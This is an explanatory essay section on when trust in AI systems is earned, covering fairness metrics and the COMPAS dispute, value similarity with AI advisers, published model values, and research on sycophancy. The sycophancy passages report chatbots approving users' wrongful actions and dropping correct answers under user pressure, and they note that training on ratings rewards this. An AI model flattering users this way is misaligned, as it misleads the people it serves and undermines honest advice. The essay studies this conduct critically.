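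If the base rates differ, a system that makes mistakes can't have the same predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups. The bank could lower Group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep its flags 80% right, but it would then flag only 25 good payers and 100 defaulters, and would lend to the other 400 defaulters. Or it could predict defaults in Group A more accurately, so that it still caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of good payers. Then 94% of Group A's flags would be right but only 80% of Group B's, and a flagged applicant from Group B could object that her flag was weaker evidence than a Group A applicant's.

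### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to have been rated low risk. Northpointe replied that high-risk ratings were correct at about the same rate for both races, and other critics of ProPublica showed that COMPAS was well calibrated.

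Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. By the formula, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, even if COMPAS had identified the same share of reoffenders in both groups. COMPAS identified a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants, which widened the gap further. Some critics said ProPublica had set its cut-off for "high risk" too low, at 4, but a large gap remained with a cut-off of 7.

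This explains why Northpointe couldn't have satisfied everyone, but it doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. The base rates count only recorded reoffending. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the 12-point difference comes from policing, and a score can have perfect predictive parity on those records and still exaggerate the risk that black defendants pose.

What courts do with the score also matters. Suppose judges added 12 months to the sentence of everyone flagged. With the error rates in the bank example, people from Group A who would never have reoffended would spend an average of 1.8 months longer in prison than similar people from Group B. If a flag instead brought help, such as the taxi vouchers and court reminders that D'Cruz and colleagues propose, the same errors would give Group A more help than it needed. Chouldechova herself insists that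 fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

"Fair" is therefore too vague to serve as a contract, meaning the behaviour someone trusts a system to show. Northpointe could say that COMPAS kept its promise to be fair, and ProPublica that it broke it, while agreeing on every number. A usable contract would name the measure, the groups and the largest difference allowed. A bank might promise, for example, that the share of applicants who would repay but are refused will differ by no more than two percentage points between men and women. It should also commit to the measure before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever one it passes. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* found something similar in research on AI ethics, where the meaning of trustworthiness is contested and the people with the power to define it shape it.

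The measure that belongs in the contract depends on the decision. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit jobs and university admissions, where the law may require them, but are hard to justify for predicting crime. Someone who fears a wrongful refusal can judge her risk from the false positive rate, but not from predictive value, the measure the officer uses.

### Do people trust fairer systems more?

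If fairness earns trust, people should trust a fairer system more. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which the more fairness the researchers introduced, the fairer people thought the system was and the more they trusted its decisions. But people can respond only to fairness they can perceive, and other experiments suggest that they usually rely on something else.

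People judge an AI system mostly by the result it gives them. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, presented 929 people with four situations in which an AI system allocated something, and varied whether the result was good for the participants and how much they learned about the process. A favourable result predicted perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system better than any other single factor. Explaining more of the process had no overall effect, which surprised the researchers. They also cite earlier findings that people can rate a decision-maker well after a good result even when they know the process was biased. *I think this is fair* (2025) didn't tell participants whether they themselves had received good or bad credit, so that the result wouldn't sway their judgement of the system.

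People also react to the fact that an algorithm made the decision. In *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues combined 53 studies with 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions about staff are associated with lower perceived fairness and lower trust. This suspicion may be reasonable, but it isn't a response to how any particular algorithm treats people. For mechanical tasks such as scheduling, people judge algorithms and humans to be about equally fair, according to the reviews summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Nearly all the evidence on the public's views comes from Western democracies.

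People seem to mind discrimination less when an algorithm does it than when a person does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022) attributes this to people being less inclined to see an algorithm as motivated by prejudice. People were also less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated, and gave it less credit when its algorithm, rather than its employees, reduced gender inequality. A company that automates its decisions may therefore have less incentive to make them fair.

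The people a system insults may react more strongly. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Petzel and Sowerby, in which prejudiced exchanges with language models made members of stigmatised groups see the models as less trustworthy and feel less inclined to use them. Open prejudice is easy to notice, but an applicant can't react to a model ranking her application lower if she doesn't know it happened.

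Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* that scholars and policymakers want designers to take people's perceptions of fairness into account. It makes sense to do so when deciding what an explanation should cover or how an appeal should work. But if people who get the decision they wanted think almost any system is fair, a high average rating may show only that the system decides in most people's favor.

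### What people want from a procedure

Wang and colleagues asked each of 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times. They varied the descriptions at random to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a system.

| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
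| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 points |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 points |

People valued having a human decide about as much as sparing one qualified applicant in five from a wrongful rejection. The experiment gave no information about how good the human was. That could matter, because *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that the profile of the person who steps in affects how people judge that person's ability and integrity, and therefore how fair the process seems.

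The researchers also wanted to know why people value an appeal. The value people placed on one hardly changed as the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, and the same was true of the audit and the option to ask for a human. If people valued appeals for correcting errors, they should have valued them more at the higher rate. Appeals that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would rescue 15 of every 100 qualified applicants at 30%, but only 5 at 10%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people value procedure partly for its own sake, because it treats them as someone whose objections count. It's also possible that people didn't make this calculation, since nobody told them how often appeals succeed. And they were choosing between descriptions, which is different from trusting a real employer.

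It is reasonable to value a hearing for its own sake, but a company can exploit this. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which people thought a decision was fairer when they had a say, even if it came too late to change the decision. An employer could therefore make its hiring system seem fairer by adding an appeal form that never gets anyone hired. People can ask how many appeals succeed to find out whether the process is real.

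### The preference for discretion

In their 2022 experiments, Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz tested whether people value having a human decide or value the human's ability to bend the rules. Students worked in pairs, earning money by positioning sliders on a screen, and one randomly chosen member of each pair had their earnings doubled. Other students, the deciders, had proposed rules for sharing the total, such as equal shares or shares by merit, and a computer drew one of their proposals. The workers knew how the rule had been chosen but not which rule it was. For 10 cents, they could choose who would apply it.

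In the first experiment, workers could pay for either a computer that would apply the rule as it stood or a human who could switch to another rule after seeing what each worker had earned. Of the 60 workers, 55% paid for the human, 18% paid for the computer and the rest paid for neither. In the second experiment, the human could still switch rules but would lose the whole €10 fee for doing so. Of the 58 workers, 14% paid for the human, 19% paid for the computer and 67% paid for neither. People seem to have wanted someone who could make an exception, and to have had little interest in a human who would only apply the rule.

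It is less clear whether discretion would have helped them. Only 4 of the 20 deciders who were free to change the rule did so, and all four went back to the rule they had originally proposed. That looks more like insisting on their own idea of fairness than showing mercy to a particular worker. The sample was also small and came from a technical university.

Consistency is also part of fair procedure, and discretion conflicts with it because a loan officer may make exceptions only for people like himself. An applicant with an unusual and honest excuse has reason to prefer discretion, but one who expects the officer to dislike people like her is probably safer with a fixed rule, provided the rule doesn't disadvantage her group.

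### Openness about possible bias

A system can also tell people where it might be biased. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, had 160 people guess the calories in 15 dishes from photographs. An AI assistant then gave its guess with an explanation, and participants chose whether to submit their own guess or the assistant's. A quarter of them saw a plain explanation. The others saw explanations that stressed how confident the assistant was, how it had reached its answer or where bias could have entered. For one curry, the bias explanation warned that the people who had labelled the photograph were all Western and none was a chef.

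The researchers counted trust as appropriate in a round if the participant identified the better guesser and also chose it, with ties counting either way. By that standard, openness about bias did best. But participants often chose the better guesser after indicating that the other was better, and including those rounds changes the results.

| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Right choice, wrong belief | Right choice in all |
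|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.8% | 32.7% | 74.5% |
| Honest about confidence | 43.3% | 28.5% | 71.8% |
| Transparent about the process | 41.0% | 30.2% | 71.2% |
| Open about possible bias | 55.2% | 21.8% | 77.0% |

Openness about bias raised appropriate trust, measured by participants' stated beliefs, by 13.4 percentage points over the plain explanation, but raised the share of right choices by only 2.5 points. The belief measure is a little uncertain because participants ticked a box if they thought the assistant could do better than they could, so someone who forgot to tick it counted as trusting herself more.

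The study does show that people can feel more trust without trusting more appropriately. Participants also kept a running rating of their trust from 0 to 100, and only the explanations that stressed honesty clearly raised it, by about 8 points. Those explanations had almost no effect on appropriate trust.

It is odd that a warning about bias worked by making people trust the assistant more, as Mehrotra and colleagues report. One participant thought an assistant that admitted to biased data was "more trustworthy than my common sense". The assistant was right in 11 of the 15 rounds, so trusting it more was usually a good idea. With a worse assistant, the same warning might have led people astray. And nobody in the study suffered any unfairness, so the results concern candour about bias and can't show how people respond to a system that treats them worse than others. (Explanations can also mislead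 people outright, which is a separate problem.)

### Can people tell from their own case?

A loan applicant sees only the decision on her own application. Suppose a bank refuses 5% of good payers from Group B. A woman from Group A is sure that she would repay, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that the bank refuses good payers from her group at the same rate and a 10% chance that it refuses 20% of them. If the bank refuses her, the chance that it is unfair rises to about 31%, which gives her reason to be suspicious, though it is still more likely that the bank is fair and she was unlucky. If the bank accepts her, the chance falls only to 8.6%, so she has learned almost nothing about whether it is fair. Even at the unfair bank, four out of five good payers from her group get their loans, and the results of Esch and colleagues suggest that most of them will think the bank is fair.

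Applicants could not find out whether a bank wrongly refuses one group more often than another, even by pooling their results. They would need about 75 good payers from each group to have an 80% chance of telling a refusal rate of 20% from one of 5%, and nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid, because the bank never lent to those people. ProPublica could count wrongly flagged defendants because the records showed what people with high scores went on to do. The loan officer can't identify the wrongly refused applicants either, since she only finds out which borrowers default. A bank could estimate its false positive rate by lending to a small random sample of the people its system flags and seeing how many repay.

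Hiring has the same difficulty and is automating quickly. A survey cited by Wang and colleagues found that the share of American organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. If a company uses a language model to screen CVs, a tester can check it for bias without knowing who would have done the job well. She submits each CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and changes nothing else. Suppose the model's decision changes for 20 of 200 CVs, and in 16 of those cases the woman's name does worse. If the model had no bias either way, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Yet the name made no difference for the other 180 CVs, and the 20 affected applicants would each have received an ordinary rejection.

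This test finds only one sort of unfairness. A model that marks applicants down for gaps in employment would treat both versions of a CV alike, but it would still reject more women than men if more women had left work to care for children. To detect that, someone has to compare the results for whole groups.

A person's own good treatment is poor evidence that a system is fair, because an unfair system would probably have treated her just as well. Trust based on it is mostly unearned. To judge whether the system is fair, she has to rely on someone who has compared many cases. Of the features Wang and colleagues tested, only an independent audit provides this comparison, and job seekers valued it least. Appeals could also provide it if employers published how many succeed in each group. Otherwise, an appeal may get one applicant her interview without anyone noticing that the system has rejected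 a hundred others for the same reason.

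## Are shared moral values a reason to trust?

Suppose the woman who takes warfarin spends a week in hospital with a bleed and lets an AI assistant answer her email. She tells it to keep people informed. When her manager asks why she is away, the assistant could tell him about the bleed, tell him only that she is ill, or claim that she is on holiday. Her instruction doesn't settle which reply to give, so the choice depends on how the assistant weighs honesty against her privacy.

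Longer instructions wouldn't have helped much. Even if only ten yes-or-no considerations mattered in answering email, such as whether the sender is family and whether the matter is urgent, she would have 1,024 combinations to cover. The assistant's record may not help either, because moral dilemmas tend to be new and rare, as *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) points out. Yet she might happily leave her inbox to a friend who had never answered an email for her. She knows what he cares about, so she can predict roughly how he would handle a case that neither of them had thought of.

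Values here are the things someone treats as important when choosing, and how much weight each gets. An AI system's choices can follow such a weighting whether or not the system cares about anything. If a user finds this weighting acceptable, she has a reason to trust the system in new cases. But users can't see the weighting itself. They see opinions, individual decisions and stated reasons, and most research measures how these affect trust.

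### Salient value similarity

Few people can check for themselves whether a nuclear power station is safe, so they must decide whether to trust the people who run and regulate it. In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) proposed that people trust those who seem to share their salient values, the values that matter for the issue at hand. They surveyed students at the University of Zurich about nuclear power, pesticides and artificial sweetener, and the answers fitted their theory well. Students who saw more similarity in values had more trust, and those with more trust saw larger benefits and smaller risks.

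But a student who already likes nuclear power may trust the people who run it because she likes it, and only then assume that they share her values. *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2006) lists value similarity as one of at least three approaches to explaining trust.

In *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) avoided the problem by deciding which advisers would share a participant's values. Their 152 students first agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as that money matters more than most things. The students then estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding and mining, with advice from two advisers, each represented by a photograph of a person. One adviser's errors had a standard deviation of 5% of the true figure, and the other's had one of 20%. One adviser had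 supposedly given the same answers as the student to all five statements, and the other had supposedly given the opposite answers. The adviser with the same answers was the more accurate one for half the students and the less accurate one for the other half.

The students saw the true figures for 16 rounds, and afterwards they gave more weight to the adviser who had been more accurate. Separately, they trusted an adviser more for sharing their values. This extra trust was unearned, because the researchers had assigned the values without regard to accuracy, and an adviser's opinion about money has no bearing on how dangerous hang-gliding is. Students also trusted advisers of their own sex and age group more.

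Outside the laboratory, values can affect the quality of advice. A group that campaigns to legalise cannabis has a motive to understate its risks, and people who know what the group wants can allow for that. Shared values are a better reason to trust an adviser when the adviser could gain by misleading someone than when only the adviser's skill at estimating is in doubt.

### Tests with artificial agents

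Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tested the theory on AI agents. Their 89 participants filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, achievement and benevolence (care for people close to oneself). The researchers then built five agents for each participant. The first agent's advice reflected the participant's two highest-ranked values, the second's reflected the next two, and so on.

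The task was to rescue a hostage from a building. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but the rest of their advice differed. One agent, which stood for security and self-direction, recommended handing the kidnapper to the police but let the participant choose the equipment.

The design didn't work as planned, because participants thought the second and third agents shared their values more than the first did. The researchers suspect that the general questionnaire missed the values that matter in a hostage rescue, and that some participants saw different values in the advice than its writers intended. So they dropped the five categories and compared each participant's ratings of similarity and trust. Participants tended to trust agents more when they rated them as more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.46, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a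 perfect match. Similarity ratings accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust ratings.

Each person gave both ratings within minutes, so someone who simply liked an agent's advice may have rated it higher on both. All five agents had the same information about the building, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the more trusted ones deserved more trust. Mehrotra and colleagues still encourage designers to build agents that express human values, because people will trust them more.

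People can also distrust a system that shares their values. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) simulated a person and a robot who each put some weight on protecting the person's health. When danger was low, trust stayed high even if the weights differed, but when danger was high, a mismatch destroyed trust. When both were extremely cautious, trust was generally low despite the match. Caution worked better in the long run, but taking risks usually worked better in the short run, so the robot seemed overcautious. A patient may likewise find a doctor overcautious when the doctor's advice keeps her from getting ill.

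Shared values also have a mixed effect on reliance. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (2023), Narayanan, Yu and colleagues had people decide who should receive a kidney, with recommendations from an AI whose ethical preferences were similar or dissimilar to their own. The dissimilar AI influenced their decisions more overall, but people were more likely to defer to the similar AI when they disagreed with it.

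These results are consistent because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often. Suppose a similar AI disagrees with someone in 10 of 100 cases and changes her mind in half of them, while a dissimilar AI disagrees in 40 and changes her mind in a quarter. The similar AI is twice as persuasive when it disagrees, but it changes only 5 decisions, while the dissimilar AI changes 10.

### Sharing a decision or sharing the reasons

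An adviser can reach the conclusion a user favours for reasons the user rejects, or start from the user's values and reach the opposite conclusion. In the preprint *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) distinguish "decision alignment", agreement with the decision that a user's values favour, from "reason alignment", agreement with the values behind that decision.

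The researchers recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain, who completed a version of Schwartz's questionnaire and read eight everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma set two values against each other, and the researchers assumed that a participant favoured the decision that matched the value she had scored higher. Three AI advisers then replied, and participants chose which one they would ask if they faced a similar decision. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation at work. The replies below are for a participant who values benevolence above achievement, and the last column covers all eight dilemmas.

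| Adviser shares | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows your friend that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows your competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |

The adviser that shared only the reasons did better than each of the others, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative to the decision they favour, as long as it starts from what they care about. This is plausible, since someone who wanted only to hear their own opinion would have little reason to ask for advice.

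But the result doesn't show that people were attracted by shared reasons. The two advisers that recommended the party gave different reasons, and participants chose them about equally often. The most popular adviser was the only one that recommended staying home. The researchers had also prepared a reply that recommended staying home for the sake of success at work, but participants never saw it, so nobody can tell whether they liked the popular adviser's reasons or only its recommendation. Differences in reasons were also hard to notice. When other people compared replies that recommended the same thing, they rated the difference between the reasons at an average of 3.02 on a scale from 1 (the same) to 5 (clearly different).

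Some participants may have preferred the popular adviser because they agreed with its recommendation. The researchers inferred participants' favoured decisions from the questionnaire, but a person can value friendship above success and still want to stay home and prepare. The adviser would then have given her a caring reason to do what she already wanted. If this explains the preference, the adviser's lead should be larger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success. It seems to have been, though the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

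Participants then considered six new tasks, such as replying to someone close after a conflict, screening job candidates and dividing a donation among charities, without seeing how the advisers would handle them. For each task, they chose an adviser to consult and an adviser to act on their behalf, and could refuse them all in either role. They refused every adviser 12% of the time for consulting and 38% for acting. The tasks were the same, so the difference comes from the role. For drafting messages to friends, which involved different situations, they refused 27% of the time. The adviser that shared only the reasons lost its lead, and none of the three was reliably ahead.

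It makes sense to refuse more often when an assistant would act alone, because a user can ignore bad advice but can't take back an email the assistant has already sent. Strong values may also make people less willing to use an adviser, even a well-matched one. The third of participants whose questionnaires showed the weakest preference between competing values refused in 5% of choices about consulting and 16% of choices about drafting. The third with the strongest preference refused in 17% and 41%, respectively.

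All these choices were hypothetical, so no adviser sent a message or rejected a job candidate, and nobody was affected by the results. The experiment measured which adviser people preferred but couldn't show whether any adviser deserved trust.

### Agreeing with a chatbot's opinions

Users learn a chatbot's opinions more easily than its values. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain each discuss a topic with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes. Topics included higher taxes for the rich and experiments on animals. They instructed the model to take a randomly chosen side and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

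People trusted the model more when it argued for their side. The correlation between their own opinion and their trust was 0.29 when the model argued in favour and −0.24 when it argued against. They also judged a model that agreed with them to be warmer, more competent and more persuasive. Sharing a personality with the model had no such benefit, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

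The same model argued both sides, so the side it took was not evidence of its competence. A company could therefore raise users' trust by having its chatbot take their side, without improving the chatbot.

People rated the model as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further towards its side when it disagreed. Part of this difference may be statistical, because people who happen to give an unusually extreme answer the first time tend to answer closer to the middle the second time. That shift looks like persuasion if the model disagreed with them and like resistance if it agreed. Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, this effect can't explain the average movement of about 0.2 points towards the model's side on a five-point scale. People who think they are safe from influence by a chatbot they disagree with may be mistaken.

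### Distrust of utilitarian advisers

A utilitarian adviser recommends whatever produces the best total outcome, even if it harms someone. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied how people react to such advice from humans and from AI. According to Digital Journal, people trusted advisers who followed moral rules more, especially in dilemmas about directly harming someone. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* adds that people expected AI to be more utilitarian than humans and trusted it less for that reason.

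Participants who agreed with an AI's decision still expected to disagree with it in future. This may be prejudice against machines, but it can also be sensible, because one decision doesn't reveal the reasons behind it. Two advisers might both say that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, one because she thinks killing him is wrong and the other because he thinks the scandal would keep people away from hospitals. If the surgeon could keep the killing secret, only the first would still object. A patient would want to know in advance which of these reasons her adviser holds.

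People have good reason to distrust an adviser that would sacrifice them whenever doing so would save more lives. They might still want a public health agency to save as many lives as it can, so their distrust depends on the role. It also rests on an expectation that AI in general would make such sacrifices. That may be wrong about a particular chatbot, and users can test it by asking the chatbot about several dilemmas.

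The severity of a case may also change how people judge utilitarian advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency in severe cases, particularly when it recommended the utilitarian option. This is consistent with Myers and Everett, because people can regard an adviser as a serious moral thinker and still not trust it with their lives.

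### What agreement is worth as evidence

A chatbot that agrees with its user may only be repeating her opinions. Suppose the woman with the email assistant thinks it is equally likely to have settled values she would accept or to repeat whatever its user seems to think. In the first case it would agree with her on 80% of moral questions, and in the second on all of them. A single disagreement would rule out the second case, but if it agrees with her ten times in a row, the chance that it is repeating her opinions rises from 50% to about 90%.

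An assistant that only repeats her opinions is also useless in the cases where she most needs shared values. She has never told it what she thinks about hiding an illness from a manager, so it has no opinion of hers to repeat. An assistant that had learned how she weighs honesty and privacy could work out a reply, and could warn her when one of her requests went against what she cares about.

She could check for mirroring by asking a friend with opposite views to put the same question to the assistant. If it agrees with both of them, its agreement gives her very little reason to trust it. This test works only for questions whose answer shouldn't depend on who asks. A good adviser might properly give two people different answers about whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children.

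Even when a system really shares its user's values, those values can be bad. Suppose a landlord would rather not let flats to immigrants, and his assistant judges applications exactly as he would. He can trust it to do what he wants, but immigrants who apply have good reason not to trust it. A user's values can also be bad by her own standards. If she is furious with her sister, she may want an assistant to write a cruel email, then wish a week later that it had objected.

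A defender of shared values could answer that a system should match the values a person would hold on reflection. But then it matters more that the values are acceptable than that they are hers. People may even want a system to have different standards from their own. For example, a man who would lie to protect a friend might not want an assistant to be willing to do the same, since it writes to millions of people, including him.

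### Whose values should a system follow?

A system that serves people who disagree can't match all their values, and taking a vote may not settle the matter. Suppose three doctors must tell a system what should count most in allocating kidneys. The first ranks waiting time first, then expected benefit, then urgency. The second ranks benefit first, then urgency, then waiting time. The third ranks urgency first, then waiting time, then benefit. Two of the three put waiting time above benefit, two put benefit above urgency, and two put urgency above waiting time. Whichever principle the system puts first, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

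Developers who choose a chatbot's values gain considerable power over users' moral judgements. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people followed the chatbot's moral advice even when it gave no reasons.

One response is personal alignment, in which each assistant follows its user's values. This allows for disagreement and suits decisions that mainly affect the user, such as whether to leave a safe job to paint, but it doesn't help the landlord's applicants. It is also harder than it sounds. The questionnaire that Mehrotra and colleagues used failed to predict which agent people would find most similar to themselves, and in Park's experiment, the adviser that matched people's questionnaires on both counts wasn't the one they most wanted to ask. Eder and colleagues add that if every chatbot takes its user's side, groups may end up with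 different versions of the facts.

Common minimum standards would instead bind every system, whatever its user wants. Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and that the principles they follow, including laws, norms and ethical standards, should come from fair, society-wide deliberation. The applicants could then trust the landlord's assistant not to discriminate without sharing or knowing his values. But people who disagree deeply may agree on only a few standards. A rule against discrimination is no help with the manager's question about why the woman is away. Someone also has to organise the deliberation, and countries may reach different results.

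Developers can also publish the values they intend their models to have, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Users can read these documents as contracts, which means they don't have to share the values, only know what they are and decide whether they can accept them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution rules out even white lies. A user who tells white lies herself can still rely on that, and if Claude falsely told her manager that she was on holiday, she could point to the passage it had broken. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of a company that builds a product on the model, and that company's instructions above the user's. A user may dislike this order, but she knows from it whose instructions will prevail when they conflict with hers.

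These documents have faults as contracts. The developer writes them alone and can change them. Much of what they cover depends on judgement, so two readers can disagree about whether a reply was "caring" as easily as Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair. They also describe what the company intended, so they would read the same if the training had failed. Trust based only on the document is therefore unearned, and someone has to test whether the model behaves as the document says.

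The three approaches can be combined, because they suit different parts of a decision. A common rule could forbid all assistants from revealing a user's illness without her consent. Within that rule, the woman could choose whether her assistant tells her manager that she is ill or only that she is away. If the developer's published values rule out lying, she would know before she went into hospital that the assistant wouldn't invent a holiday for her, even if she asked.

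## What makes people trust a system that has not earned it?

A company can make its chatbot agree with users, sound confident, explain its answers and chat like a person without making those answers any more accurate, so trust that comes from these qualities alone is unearned. The evidence that they raise trust is fairly strong for agreement and confident wording, weaker for explanations and mixed for human-like design.

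### Flattery

A sycophantic model may accept a false claim because the user made it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a less noticeable kind of sycophancy, in which a model approves of the user's actions. For example, if a man writes that he thinks he treated his sister badly, the chatbot might flatter him by disagreeing and saying he did what was right for him.

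The study, which *Science* published in March, compared 11 models with people.

| Texts | Number | People approved | Models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts about quarrels in which readers blamed the poster | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

One of the Reddit posters had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

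The study's best-known result is that models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to mean percentage points, since the charts show each model's difference from the human rate. A relative rise of 49% would take a human rate of 39% only to 58%. The rates leave out replies that didn't clearly approve or disapprove. For requests for advice, this left a median of 885 replies per model, so a typical model took no clear side on most requests.

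Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel described on Reddit, where readers had blamed the poster. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much a sycophantic adviser raised or lowered people's ratings on seven-point scales.

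| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

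In their messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

Approval from a chatbot that approves of nearly everyone is weak evidence that someone is in the right. Suppose half the people who ask about a quarrel are in the wrong, and a chatbot approves of 90% of those in the right and 51% of those in the wrong. Someone who gets its approval then has a 64% chance of being in the right. If it approved of only 10% of those in the wrong, the chance would be 90%. Participants seem not to have taken this into account, since they often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Some of the sycophantic chatbot's verdicts may have been fair, since nobody knows who was right in the real quarrels.

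Lower trust did not protect people from the flattery either. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for integrity, but its replies changed their view of the quarrel just as much. Warning labels may not protect people either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label, and found that labels changed what people thought of the chatbot without reducing its effect on them.

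### Does flattery raise trust, or does criticism lower it?

These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show which of the two changed people's trust. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be gently agreeable, one told to agree almost regardless of the facts, and one left at its default behaviour. They tested each version on questions with known answers while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. They also had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions.

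| Version | Correct after pressure | Trust compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Lower (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) |
| Default | 59.6% | – |
| Gently agreeable | 44.7% | No clear difference |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | No clear difference |

Extra flattery did not raise trust above the default, which suggests that disagreement lowers trust more than flattery raises it. But the default version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, so it may have gained whatever trust flattery can add.

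People did not know they were preferring the less accurate assistant, because they were discussing opinions and could not see how each version did on factual questions. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so some people may have disliked how it disagreed. Cheng's first experiment separated tone from agreement by using two versions of each reply, one in a warm, human style and one in a neutral, machine-like style. Style made no clear difference to how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Similarly, in the experiment by Eder and colleagues, agreement raised people's trust but a matching personality did not.

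### Why companies end up with flattering models

Training on human ratings rewards agreement if raters prefer it, and Naveed and Fain cite earlier research finding that raters could prefer answers that agreed with the user even when those answers were no more truthful. Training can amplify a slight preference. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time. The model that predicts their ratings will then score agreement a little higher, and a chatbot trained only to maximise that score would agree every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a chatbot, which weakens the effect.

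Cheng and colleagues think training on users' approval has probably already made models more sycophantic, though they did not test this. They add that companies have little reason to stop the sycophancy, because people in their experiments were about 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic adviser. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who did not work on the study, compares the result to social media, which also learns what keeps each user engaged.

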